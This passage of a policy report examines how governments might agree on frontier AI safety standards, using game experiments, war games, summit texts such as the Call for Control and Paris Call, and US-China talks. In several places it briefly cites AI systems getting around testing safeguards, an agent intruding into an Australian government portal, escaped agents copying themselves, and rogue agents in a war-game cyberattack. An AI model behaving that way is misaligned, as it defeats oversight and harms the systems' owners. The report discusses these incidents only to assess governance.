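| Barrett and Dannenberg | 10 | 150 | 80% |
| | 10 | 145 to 155 | 40% |
| | 10 | 140 to 160, or wider | 0% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, Australia | 6 | 120 | 90% |
| | 6 | 0 to 240 | 30% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, online | 5 | 100 (half the money) | 100% |
| | 5 | 50 to 150 | 80% |
| | 5 | 150 (three-quarters of the money) | 64% |
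| | 5 | 100 to 200 | 28% |

Barrett and Dannenberg counted a group as successful only if it was certain to be safe, while Hurlstone and colleagues counted every group that reached the middle of the range, which makes the Hurlstone figures for uncertain thresholds look better. Results within the online experiment can still be compared fairly with each other. Most groups succeeded without knowing the threshold when safety took half of the money, but more than a third failed when it took three-quarters, even though they knew the threshold exactly. If developers and governments behave similarly, a duty to report incidents could remain workable under much more doubt about the danger than a duty to halt training runs, because reporting costs less.

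Better information partway through the game helped only partly. Halfway through the Australian experiment, some groups learned that the threshold was within 10% of the expected value. Of these, 70% reached that value, compared with 30% of groups that received no warning, but with only ten groups in each version, the difference could be chance. A warning that narrowed the range to within 30% made almost no difference. In the online experiment, players also learned from the warning that the threshold was probably 150 instead of 100. They gave more in response, but only 28% to 36% of groups reached 150, about the same as groups that had faced the higher, uncertain target from the start. An AI incident could easily be a similar warning, showing that the danger is closer than people thought when there is less time left to respond.

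Communication seems to help when players can renew their pledges. In the online experiment, pledges made halfway through were a good guide to what a group eventually gave, unlike those made at the start. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which three players in each group of six were poorer because only they had paid in the early rounds. Groups that could exchange pledges avoided catastrophe much more often, because the rich players could signal that they would make up the difference. But players in that experiment knew the threshold, so the result doesn't show that pledges would work as well for AI.

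### How much of this applies to AI

Nobody knows what level of capability would make a model catastrophically dangerous, or even whether there is a single such level. This uncertainty is far greater than in the experiments. Cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's game collapsed when the range of possible thresholds widened from about 3% either side of the expected value to about 7%, whereas the compute thresholds proposed for AI differ by a factor of 100,000. Experimental groups do especially badly when they don't know how likely each possible threshold is, and nobody can supply those odds for AI.

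Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be seems to matter less. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, earlier experiments found that it had no effect on cooperation. This suggests that research on where the danger begins would help an agreement more than better estimates of the damage. However, the players in those experiments all knew that failure would bring a loss. A government that doubts whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe at all might need evidence about the damage first.

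In these games, contributions add up, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. But if one careless developer is enough to cause an AI disaster, extra caution by the others can't compensate. The games also don't reward players for getting ahead, whereas a developer that skips precautions may win customers or military advantage. Both differences probably make cooperation on AI harder than in the laboratory.

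Unlike the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the companies and governments in the AI race know who their rivals are and can punish them for cheating. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that when the danger point is very uncertain, fear of crossing it isn't a sufficient deterrent and an agreement needs enforcement, such as trade restrictions. Their experiment didn't include enforcement, so it shows why enforcement might be necessary but not how well it would work.

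### People in a laboratory race

Few experiments have had people take part in an AI race, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes the direct evidence as limited. In that experiment, 338 online volunteers played in pairs, each running a company developing a technology. Each round, they chose between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also brought a higher immediate payoff, whatever the rival did. Races lasted nine rounds on average, and the company that got furthest won a large prize.

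A player who won or tied risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The more often they had chosen unsafe development, the greater the risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. The data supported neither of the predictions the researchers made before the experiment, which were that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

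The researchers then looked for other patterns and found the clearest one in how players reacted to each other. When two players were level, a player who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe development if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Both patterns need confirmation from a new experiment, because the researchers found them only after their original predictions had failed.

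If the patterns are real, they suggest that early moves matter. Two players who only copy each other will keep making whichever choice they both started with, safe or unsafe. In the accompanying simulation, copying after a safe start was the most successful strategy when the maximum risk was 90%, copying after an unsafe start did best at 60%, and always being unsafe did best at 10%. For AI, this would mean that a standard is easiest to establish before developers have seen each other act unsafely, and that stopping the imitation later requires a visible change by both sides.

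The comparison with AI is weakest on visibility. The players saw their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round, whereas a company's precautions during training are mostly hidden from its competitors. Reporting and inspection would make these precautions easier to see, which should encourage restraint if the other side is being careful but could have the opposite effect if it isn't.

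The experiment also has no shared catastrophe. A setback hurts only the player who took the risk, and two unsafe players earn more in each round than two safe ones. An experiment with a shared catastrophe, like the one in the climate games, would be a much better guide to AI, especially if the players could also sign an agreement and pay to check whether the other side was keeping it.

### What happens in war games

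Role-playing exercises can combine a race, a shared catastrophe and negotiations, but so much happens in each game that it is hard to tell what caused the result. The best-documented series on AI is Intelligence Rising, in which four teams play two governments, typically those of the United States and China, and two technology companies. In each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some decisions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but all four can lose together.

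*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, from organisations such as universities, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. Eight games took place online. Most of the others were held in Britain or the United States, and none in China.

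International agreements came up repeatedly in the games, as did doubts about whether they would last. There is no reliable figure for how often players cooperated, because the facilitators filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for their conclusions. They judged that cooperation was hard and usually came only after a government had taken charge of its own companies. The Chinese team tended to do this by nationalising them, while the American team found it easier to form public-private partnerships. Until then, the companies typically raced each other and told governments that safety was important, while often giving it lower priority internally.

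This order of events fits the race models. A government that controls its companies reduces the number of racers and can make promises on their behalf. Without that control, a foreign government has little reason to believe an agreement will change what the companies do. But taking control of companies didn't solve the problem of trust. Deception was common even after teams agreed to slow down and focus on safety, and theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most frequent events in the games.

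When races continued to the end, the players often split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced system. The facilitators came to think that the best outcomes often required an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Such an agreement would lower what the race models call enmity, because losing the race would no longer threaten a government's survival. But it would be much broader than a standard for testing models, and governments may find it harder to negotiate.

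The three facilitators had a lot of influence over these results. They helped design the game, decided what followed from players' actions and co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. One purpose of the game was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be particularly concerned about those risks. If cooperation often followed government intervention, this could partly reflect what the facilitators thought was plausible.

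RAND, an American policy research institute, has run a larger series of games called Day After AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. RAND's Rich Girven reports 52 sessions over a year, using nine scenarios, with players who included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Each session lasts two hours, and the total is more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 people per session.

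Players in these exercises act as senior American national security officials advising the president. In the scenario that RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes, rogue AI agents have launched a global cyberattack, and the players have to recommend a response. A key need was to establish where the attack had come from, so that the United States could decide how to deal with other countries. This would also matter for a common standard, because a government that can't tell an accident from a deliberate attack doesn't know whether to offer the other side help or threaten it. But because the players represent only one government, the exercise can't show how often rivals would cooperate.

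Running more games of either kind wouldn't show how likely the American and Chinese governments are to reach an agreement. Players don't lose an election or a war if they make a mistake, and a British researcher playing a Chinese leader mainly reveals what British researchers believe about China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even American players struggled to switch quickly between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. The games are more useful for finding ways an agreement could fail that its drafters hadn't considered. Deception was frequent in Intelligence Rising, for example, which is a good reason to ask how a proposed treaty would detect it, even though the rate of cheating in the games is weak evidence of the rate in real life.

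### What the public and experts want

An agreement could also fail because voters don't want one, but this doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in the countries with the best data. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites polls from 2023 and 2025 and concludes that public support for limiting AI development appears plausible in places such as the United States and Britain, but calls the data for most countries sparse. This is weak evidence for an international agreement, which would need the consent of both the Chinese and American governments.

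A poll about limits may also not measure support for an agreement. Someone could want rules that bind every country but oppose rules that bind only their own, and a question that doesn't mention other countries can't distinguish these views. Telling respondents that China will continue regardless changes the policy they are judging, so a fall in support wouldn't necessarily mean they had stopped worrying about AI. A better poll would ask the same people about limits that apply only to their own country, limits that China also accepts, and limits that inspectors can check in both countries. If support rose with each step, that would suggest the public sees the problem as an assurance game.

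Finke points out that many leading figures in AI from the United States and China signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk from AI to nuclear war. Finke takes this as a reason to think that governments negotiating limits would share that belief. That is a large step, because the statement calls for reducing the risk to be a global priority but doesn't propose a treaty, and most of the people who signed it don't run governments. Finke also cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Unlike Kennedy, AI experts have to persuade someone else to act on their estimates.

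People who agree that AI should be limited may still disagree when someone has to write the rules. They may be worried about unemployment, engineered pandemics or losing control of AI systems, and each worry calls for different rules. They may also disagree about when the limits should end. Finke considers several options, including a fixed period, a decision by a council of experts and no planned end. A person who wants a short pause and a person who wants a permanent ban can both support "limits on AI", but a government can't satisfy both.

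Even a majority with clear views may have little influence if few people vote on the issue. The benefits of avoiding a disaster are spread across the whole population, while the costs of a strict standard fall mainly on a few companies that can afford to fight it. Those companies would have a reason to keep fighting after an agreement was signed. Finke expects businesses with a stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not doing so makes AI safer. Others might try to keep the limits in place after they were no longer needed.

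Even if governments overcame this opposition at home, an agreement could still fail. Groups in the threshold experiments failed even though they could afford safety and nobody was lobbying against it. A government with strong public backing for a treaty would face the same problem if it couldn't tell whether the other side would comply.

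## Summits and the United Nations since 2023

Governments have negotiated publicly over AI safety since November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The resulting texts are better evidence of what governments will accept than experiments or war games are, because ministers and heads of government agreed to them. They are weaker evidence of why a government refused, because drafts usually stay secret and a government that doesn't sign seldom has to explain itself.

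The table lists the main meetings and texts. None created a legal duty to train or test a model in a particular way.

| Meeting or text | What it asks of training or testing | Who took part or signed | Who stayed out, and the reason given | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Developers have a strong responsibility for safety, including testing | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No leading AI power | An international scientific report and more summits |
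| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Recognises that help with chemical or biological weapons could be a severe risk | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' text) | China; no public reason | A network of government testing institutes |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy | More than 60 signatories, including China | US (feared excessive regulation); Britain (too little on security) | A coalition on AI's use of energy |
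| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Voluntary initiatives only | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | No leading AI power | Announcement of future hosts |
| G7 meeting at Evian, June 2026 | Discussion with AI executives | G7 governments | China, which isn't a G7 member | The Paris Call lists it as groundwork |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | US, China, Britain and France; the text gives no reason | Support from the UN secretary-general |
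| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Means of shutting models down, including during training; outside evaluation "where appropriate" | Nine governments and nine companies | US, China, Google and Meta; the text gives no reason | A promise of common technical standards, without a date |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The American and Chinese governments both signed the Bletchley Declaration (Out-Law News, *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*). The document is about 1,300 words long (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and very little of it concerns what a developer must do. According to the passage IT-Online reproduced, companies building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing. The declaration also encourages them to be open about their plans, as far as the context allows. A developer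 would find it hard to break these commitments when training a model.

China's position at the time seemed compatible with some form of oversight. Courthouse News reported that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of technology, told the summit that AI should always remain under human control and be open to review, monitoring and tracing. He also said that every country had a right to use AI, whatever its size or strength. Developing countries have reason to like that principle, and later hosts gave it more attention than oversight.

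The Seoul summit produced more specific language, but China did not sign. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reports that ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' texts. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists protecting and promoting democratic values among its aims, which the Chinese government could hardly endorse in the sense the others intended. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records a separate statement signed by ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China. They agreed that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped terrorists or other non-state groups to get or use chemical or biological weapons. They also hoped to develop thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit, which would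 have been a first step toward a stopping rule.

The Paris statement of February 2025 did not include those thresholds. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists the statement's priorities as wider access to AI, openness, trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, and research on jobs. The French hosts also promoted a coalition to reduce AI's environmental impact, which the Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025) linked to AI's energy demand. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and said too little about national security. More detail on security might have satisfied Britain,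 but it probably would not have won over the United States.

A year later in New Delhi, both countries and China signed the declaration. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes Paris and New Delhi as signs of growing international engagement, and the number of participants did grow. But the New Delhi Declaration relied on voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, had said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, and he evidently saw no conflict between that position and the declaration.

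This is consistent with Barrett's point that an agreement can have many members because it requires little of them. It isn't a clean test of that point, since the host, the American president and the state of the technology all changed between summits. The first summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second full edition came out in 2026. The law firm Wiggin summarises it in *International AI Safety Report published* (2026). A shared account of the evidence could help governments that disagree about the danger, and such disagreement is one of the obstacles in the race models.

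### The leaders' Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a much stronger text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It calls on companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. It also calls on governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

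Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea and warned against a race to the bottom on safety. The text leaves most of the institution's design open. It neither specifies the capability thresholds nor creates a testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

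The signatories were mostly asking for duties that would fall on other countries' companies. Nine American and Chinese companies produce most of the leading models, and none of them is based in any of the 20 countries. Those countries' leaders could therefore demand mandatory testing with little burden on their own industries, but they had little power to impose it. The European Commission is a partial exception, because its president signed and it can enforce EU law against American companies that sell in Europe. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed, and El Balad's *إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي المتقدمة* noted that the document doesn't explain their absence.

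Some critics thought the Call would waste time. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said that the EU and the American government could already use existing European law and laws against computer intrusion. He thought the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible behaviour. Governments could enforce these laws without giving up on a treaty, and a court case might produce useful evidence about what happened inside a company. But these laws mostly punish a company after something has gone wrong, and European and American courts have little power over a Chinese developer that trains and uses its models in China.

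### What the Paris Call requires

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and developers together in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies. It omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds Sakana AI.

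The American and Chinese governments are on neither list, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Of the nine companies behind most leading models, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Google, Meta and xAI did not, nor did any Chinese developer.

The most specific duty is to keep a reliable way of halting any model operation "within their control", which developers promise to do even while a model is still in training or only their own staff use it. This covers stages that product law tends to miss, and an outsider could name a violation, such as training a model with no means of interrupting it. But the duty is easy to meet, because a company can normally stop a training run by cutting off the computers. The promise also doesn't specify which test result would require a company to stop, or give anyone outside the company the power to order it.

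The words "within their control" also limit the promise. A developer can't switch off an open-weight model that somebody else has downloaded, and the promise might not cover copies that an escaped agent made on another company's machines either. Developers acknowledge the danger that users will remove safeguards from open-weight models, but don't promise to prevent it.

The wording on outside evaluation leaves even more room for interpretation. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and also "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders run a few tests could reasonably claim to comply without changing anything, and one that allows no outside testing could say that evaluation wasn't appropriate for its model.

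Another passage is firmer, but it depends on national governments. All signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, with independent evaluation, throughout a model's life. There is nothing to comply with if a country's authorities have set no standards, and if countries set different ones, developers can keep the commitment without following a common standard.

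The language on incident reporting is weaker still. The signatories recognise the value of better reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments do commit to giving whistleblowers confidential channels and to publishing the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format. Developers make the same commitment. These measures could be useful. For example, an employee who knows that a company has skipped a test may be the only person able to tell a regulator.

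Comparing the Paris Call with the September text suggests which demands were dropped to get developers to sign. The leaders had asked for "mandatory" testing and "sufficient access" for evaluators, but the developers' commitments include neither phrase. However, the leaders demanded testing only before deployment, while the shutdown promise also applies during training. Companies seem to have found it easier to promise control over their own systems than to give outsiders a right to examine them. Without the drafts, nobody can be sure whether the companies asked for these changes or the hosts made them in advance.

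Only five of the 20 countries behind the September text appear on the Paris list. Together, the two texts have the support of 24 countries, none of which hosts any of the nine leading companies. The promises from OpenAI and Anthropic are the only ones from those nine companies.

Stanciuc reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) said the Paris Call lacked teeth, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had helped organise an earlier campaign, AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. The Paris Call fails that standard because it names no capability that developers must avoid and no penalty for breaking a promise. It does go further than the Bletchley Declaration, which only encouraged transparency, by committing developers to disclose what their models can do and which risks they know about. This commitment does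 not carry the qualifiers attached to outside evaluation.

### How the choice of forum affects the result

Summit participants can refuse to sign a text they dislike, so a host must either remove the terms they object to or accept fewer signatories. Agreement is harder in the G7 and the G20 (a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China) because their joint statements normally need every member's approval.

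The UN General Assembly can outvote an unwilling state, as it did in February 2026 when it approved the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. But its resolutions don't oblige states to regulate their companies. The Security Council can impose binding duties, but the United States and China can each veto them, so no UN body can force a frontier standard on either country.

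Hosts have also moved the summits away from frontier safety. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that Britain lost control of the summits it had started as more governments became interested in AI and didn't share its focus on the most advanced models. By his account, France then removed the subject from the agenda entirely. Each new host sets its own priorities, so work that one summit begins, such as Seoul's thresholds for severe risk, can be dropped before the next.

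France then held the November 2026 meeting on the subject it had set aside, so hosts can change their minds. Only weeks before, the Call for Control had cited escapes and intrusions by AI systems, and these incidents probably had more influence than any improvement in the summit process. Leicht had expected agreements to follow such shocks, but he expected narrow deals on urgent problems, made by leaders whose interests had suddenly aligned. The Paris Call covers a wide range of subjects and does not include the two governments whose interests matter most.

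Leicht raises another problem that a better forum wouldn't solve. AI changes so quickly that governments may reconsider what they want while still negotiating. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about products, but its drafters had to revise its structure after AI became an important political issue, and the law nearly failed. Heads of government had little reason to trust compromises that officials had made under different priorities. A treaty on frontier training could face the same problem if officials spent two years negotiating over bioweapons and their leaders then became more worried about unemployment. This is a further reason for the fixed revision date that Fearon's argument suggests.

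Rival venues make it easier for governments to avoid an agreement they don't want. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. It would give special attention to helping developing countries gain access to AI, which was also the theme of Wu's speech at Bletchley. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes China building the organisation in the same summer that the G7 met AI executives at Evian and the UN held a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. A government that wants help with AI can now choose a forum that offers it without strict conditions on training.

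Leicht expects the United States to be suspicious of any country that follows a Chinese-led process. Many governments would hesitate to risk this, because they depend on American chips and models. The result could be two groups of states with separate standards, each including some of the most important companies. This might still be useful if both groups required similar tests and recognised each other's results. But each group would have to trust the people who produced the other's results, and separate organisations give the two sides fewer chances to build that trust.

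The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has gone furthest toward binding law. In September 2024 it opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it the day it opened. Signing alone does not oblige a state to follow the treaty, which takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

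Even in states that ratify it, the treaty does little to regulate frontier training. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state may apply the treaty's rules or take other measures. The treaty exempts national security and research on systems that aren't yet available for use, although the research exemption doesn't apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer might argue that an agent that escapes during a test and reads private files meets this condition, but ordinary training inside a company would not. The treaty is therefore evidence that the United States could sign a binding text on AI in 2024, under President Biden, but not that it would accept inspection of a training run.

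The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), an academic study that publishes a report every five years, released its third on 10 November 2026, a day after the Paris meeting. Michael Wooldridge led the panel that wrote it. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 main findings, one of which is that AI governance is "fragmented and increasingly framed in terms of national security". The panel also found little consensus among states about the direction governance should take.

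Press accounts made the panel's assessment sound harsher. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), relying on the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri, reported that the talks had brought no progress. It said the panel criticised the declarations for having no legal force and the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they had to win. The headline refers to a five-year cycle of negotiations, but the summits began only in 2023, and five years is the interval between AI100 reports. "No progress" is accurate for binding duties but too strong for voluntary texts, whose wording had moved from encouraging openness to promising shutdown mechanisms during training. The panel is unlikely to have had time to consider the Paris Call.

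### The sovereignty objection

The American government has objected in principle to global oversight of AI. In September 2025, Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He argued that a good future with AI depended on independent, sovereign nations rather than bureaucratic management. In February 2026, the American representative objected to the UN's scientific panel on similar grounds, saying that the panel exceeded the organisation's authority and that AI governance wasn't for the UN to dictate.

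Democracies have good reasons to worry about this. Voters can't remove the head of an international agency who regulates AI badly, as they can a president. Countries without frontier developers could also vote to impose burdens that they wouldn't share. Leicht thinks that leading AI powers may see any proposal from smaller countries as a ploy to catch up. And if a global body chose the wrong rule, it would apply everywhere, and no country would be free to show that another approach worked better.

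Inspections to check compliance with a standard could mean showing outsiders a model's weights or how a company trained it. Leicht points out that earlier agreements on civilian technology generally avoided sharing information with security value. He sees AI governance as closer to disarmament, which governments have usually accepted only in dire circumstances.

The objection applies to some proposals much more than others. The UN panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, has no authority over companies. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's role as documenting scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. A state can ignore such a report without legal consequences. The Paris Call likewise leaves standards and oversight to national authorities. Neither poses much threat of foreign control, so the American refusal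 to support them probably has other causes as well. These could include dislike of regulation or a fear that weak institutions will later gain stronger powers.

Binding rules are compatible with sovereignty, since a state chooses which treaties to join. The United States has accepted foreign inspectors under arms-control agreements because it wanted the right to inspect others, and it can negotiate the terms on which it may leave. Whether a particular AI treaty would be worth joining depends on what the United States would learn about China in return for what it revealed.

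Refusing oversight also affects other countries' sovereignty. Australian voters had no say over how OpenAI tested the agent that got into their government's health-statistics portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese signed the Call for Control the same month he confirmed the intrusion. Other governments also depend on Washington's decisions about who may use American models, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June. An agreement would limit American freedom of action, but it could give these countries some influence over risks they already face.

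The obvious compromise is for each state to enforce a shared standard on its own companies, but the American and Chinese governments would then have to trust each other's regulators to report honestly. In a prisoner's dilemma, that trust would be misplaced without an independent check. A government that wants to send inspectors into its rival's data centres will probably have to admit foreign inspectors to its own. The United States has been more willing to discuss AI with China directly, including at meetings between presidents Trump and Xi, than in larger forums where a majority of smaller countries could set the terms.

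### The G20 in Florida and Manchester

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026, with the leaders' summit due in Florida on 14 and 15 December. When it took over, it named three themes: removing regulatory burdens, securing affordable energy supplies and pioneering new technologies. AI fits the third theme, but a common safety standard would be hard to reconcile with the first. The host also influences who attends. President Trump announced in November 2025 that South Africa, which later signed the Call for Control, wouldn't be invited.

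Britain has the next G20 presidency. According to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to lead a global AI agreement that leaders would ratify at the Manchester summit in November 2027. Leaders at a G20 summit can endorse an agreement politically, but they can't ratify a treaty on behalf of national parliaments. British officials would therefore have to decide early whether they wanted another declaration or a text that governments would turn into law.

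Developers helped draft ten principles that could serve as a starting point for an agreement. King Charles launched them in early December 2026 at a reception attended by executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under the principles, red lines on bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement. The principles have no enforcement or reporting requirement, and no company formally signed them. Google's involvement is still notable because it had stayed out of the Paris Call a month earlier.

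The G20 has an advantage over the Paris meeting because the American and Chinese governments are both members, but either can block the result. A British text that repeated the New Delhi Declaration might pass easily, but one that set shared limits on training would need the approval of an American government that has rejected global governance in principle.

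## Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments can each block a common standard, and in 2026 they preferred to discuss AI with each other. Their presidents met in May, September and November, and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in December. So far they have published two specific commitments, to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has described plans and understandings that go further, but his own account is the main evidence for these.

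### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments had held talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the Biden administration. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China had seen them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States had seen them as a specialised channel for managing risk. A government that wants to steady the relationship gains something from meeting even if the meeting produces no agreement.

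| Occasion in 2026 | What the governments published | What officials added in their own remarks |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Bessent: a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists |
| September, Washington | A dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for AI incidents | Trump: AI should stay "exactly where it is" |
| 10 November, speech in New York | No joint text | Bessent: expects an exchange of methods for testing models before release |
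| 19 November, Shenzhen | China's account: more communication on AI safety risks; AI under human control | Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions that use AI |

The two presidents' May agreement set no agenda. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said only that they had agreed to talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The talks began in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the planned talks as the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

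Xi visited the White House on 24 September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the private talks with Trump's public position. Trump wrote that morning that he wanted to leave AI as it was, that China agreed, and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail. Hours later, Xi said beside him that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xi did not propose limits on development, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

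The governments then published closely matching passages, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents. The American text says the next exchange will occur "by" November, while the Chinese text says "in" November. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, calls it AI. Berkowitz also pointed out that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what notice each side owed the other.

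Bessent came closest to a common standard in his speech of 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either government could join such an exchange without changing what its developers do. VOA noted that Bessent didn't say whether the incident channel was working. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

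The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI. It mentions neither military decisions nor an exchange of testing methods. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included such an agreement.

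It is hard to know what Trump and Xi agreed without a text. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a general ordered an attack and software then picked the targets without further approval, that would satisfy the second version but break the first. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so it places no requirement on how a company trains a model.

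The two militaries were also in contact that month. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that defence officials had met about crisis communications and unsafe encounters at sea, and that work on a memorandum about preventing accidents was moving slowly. It also described a joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders that lists four subjects, including nuclear risk reduction but not AI.

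### Chips and the American lead
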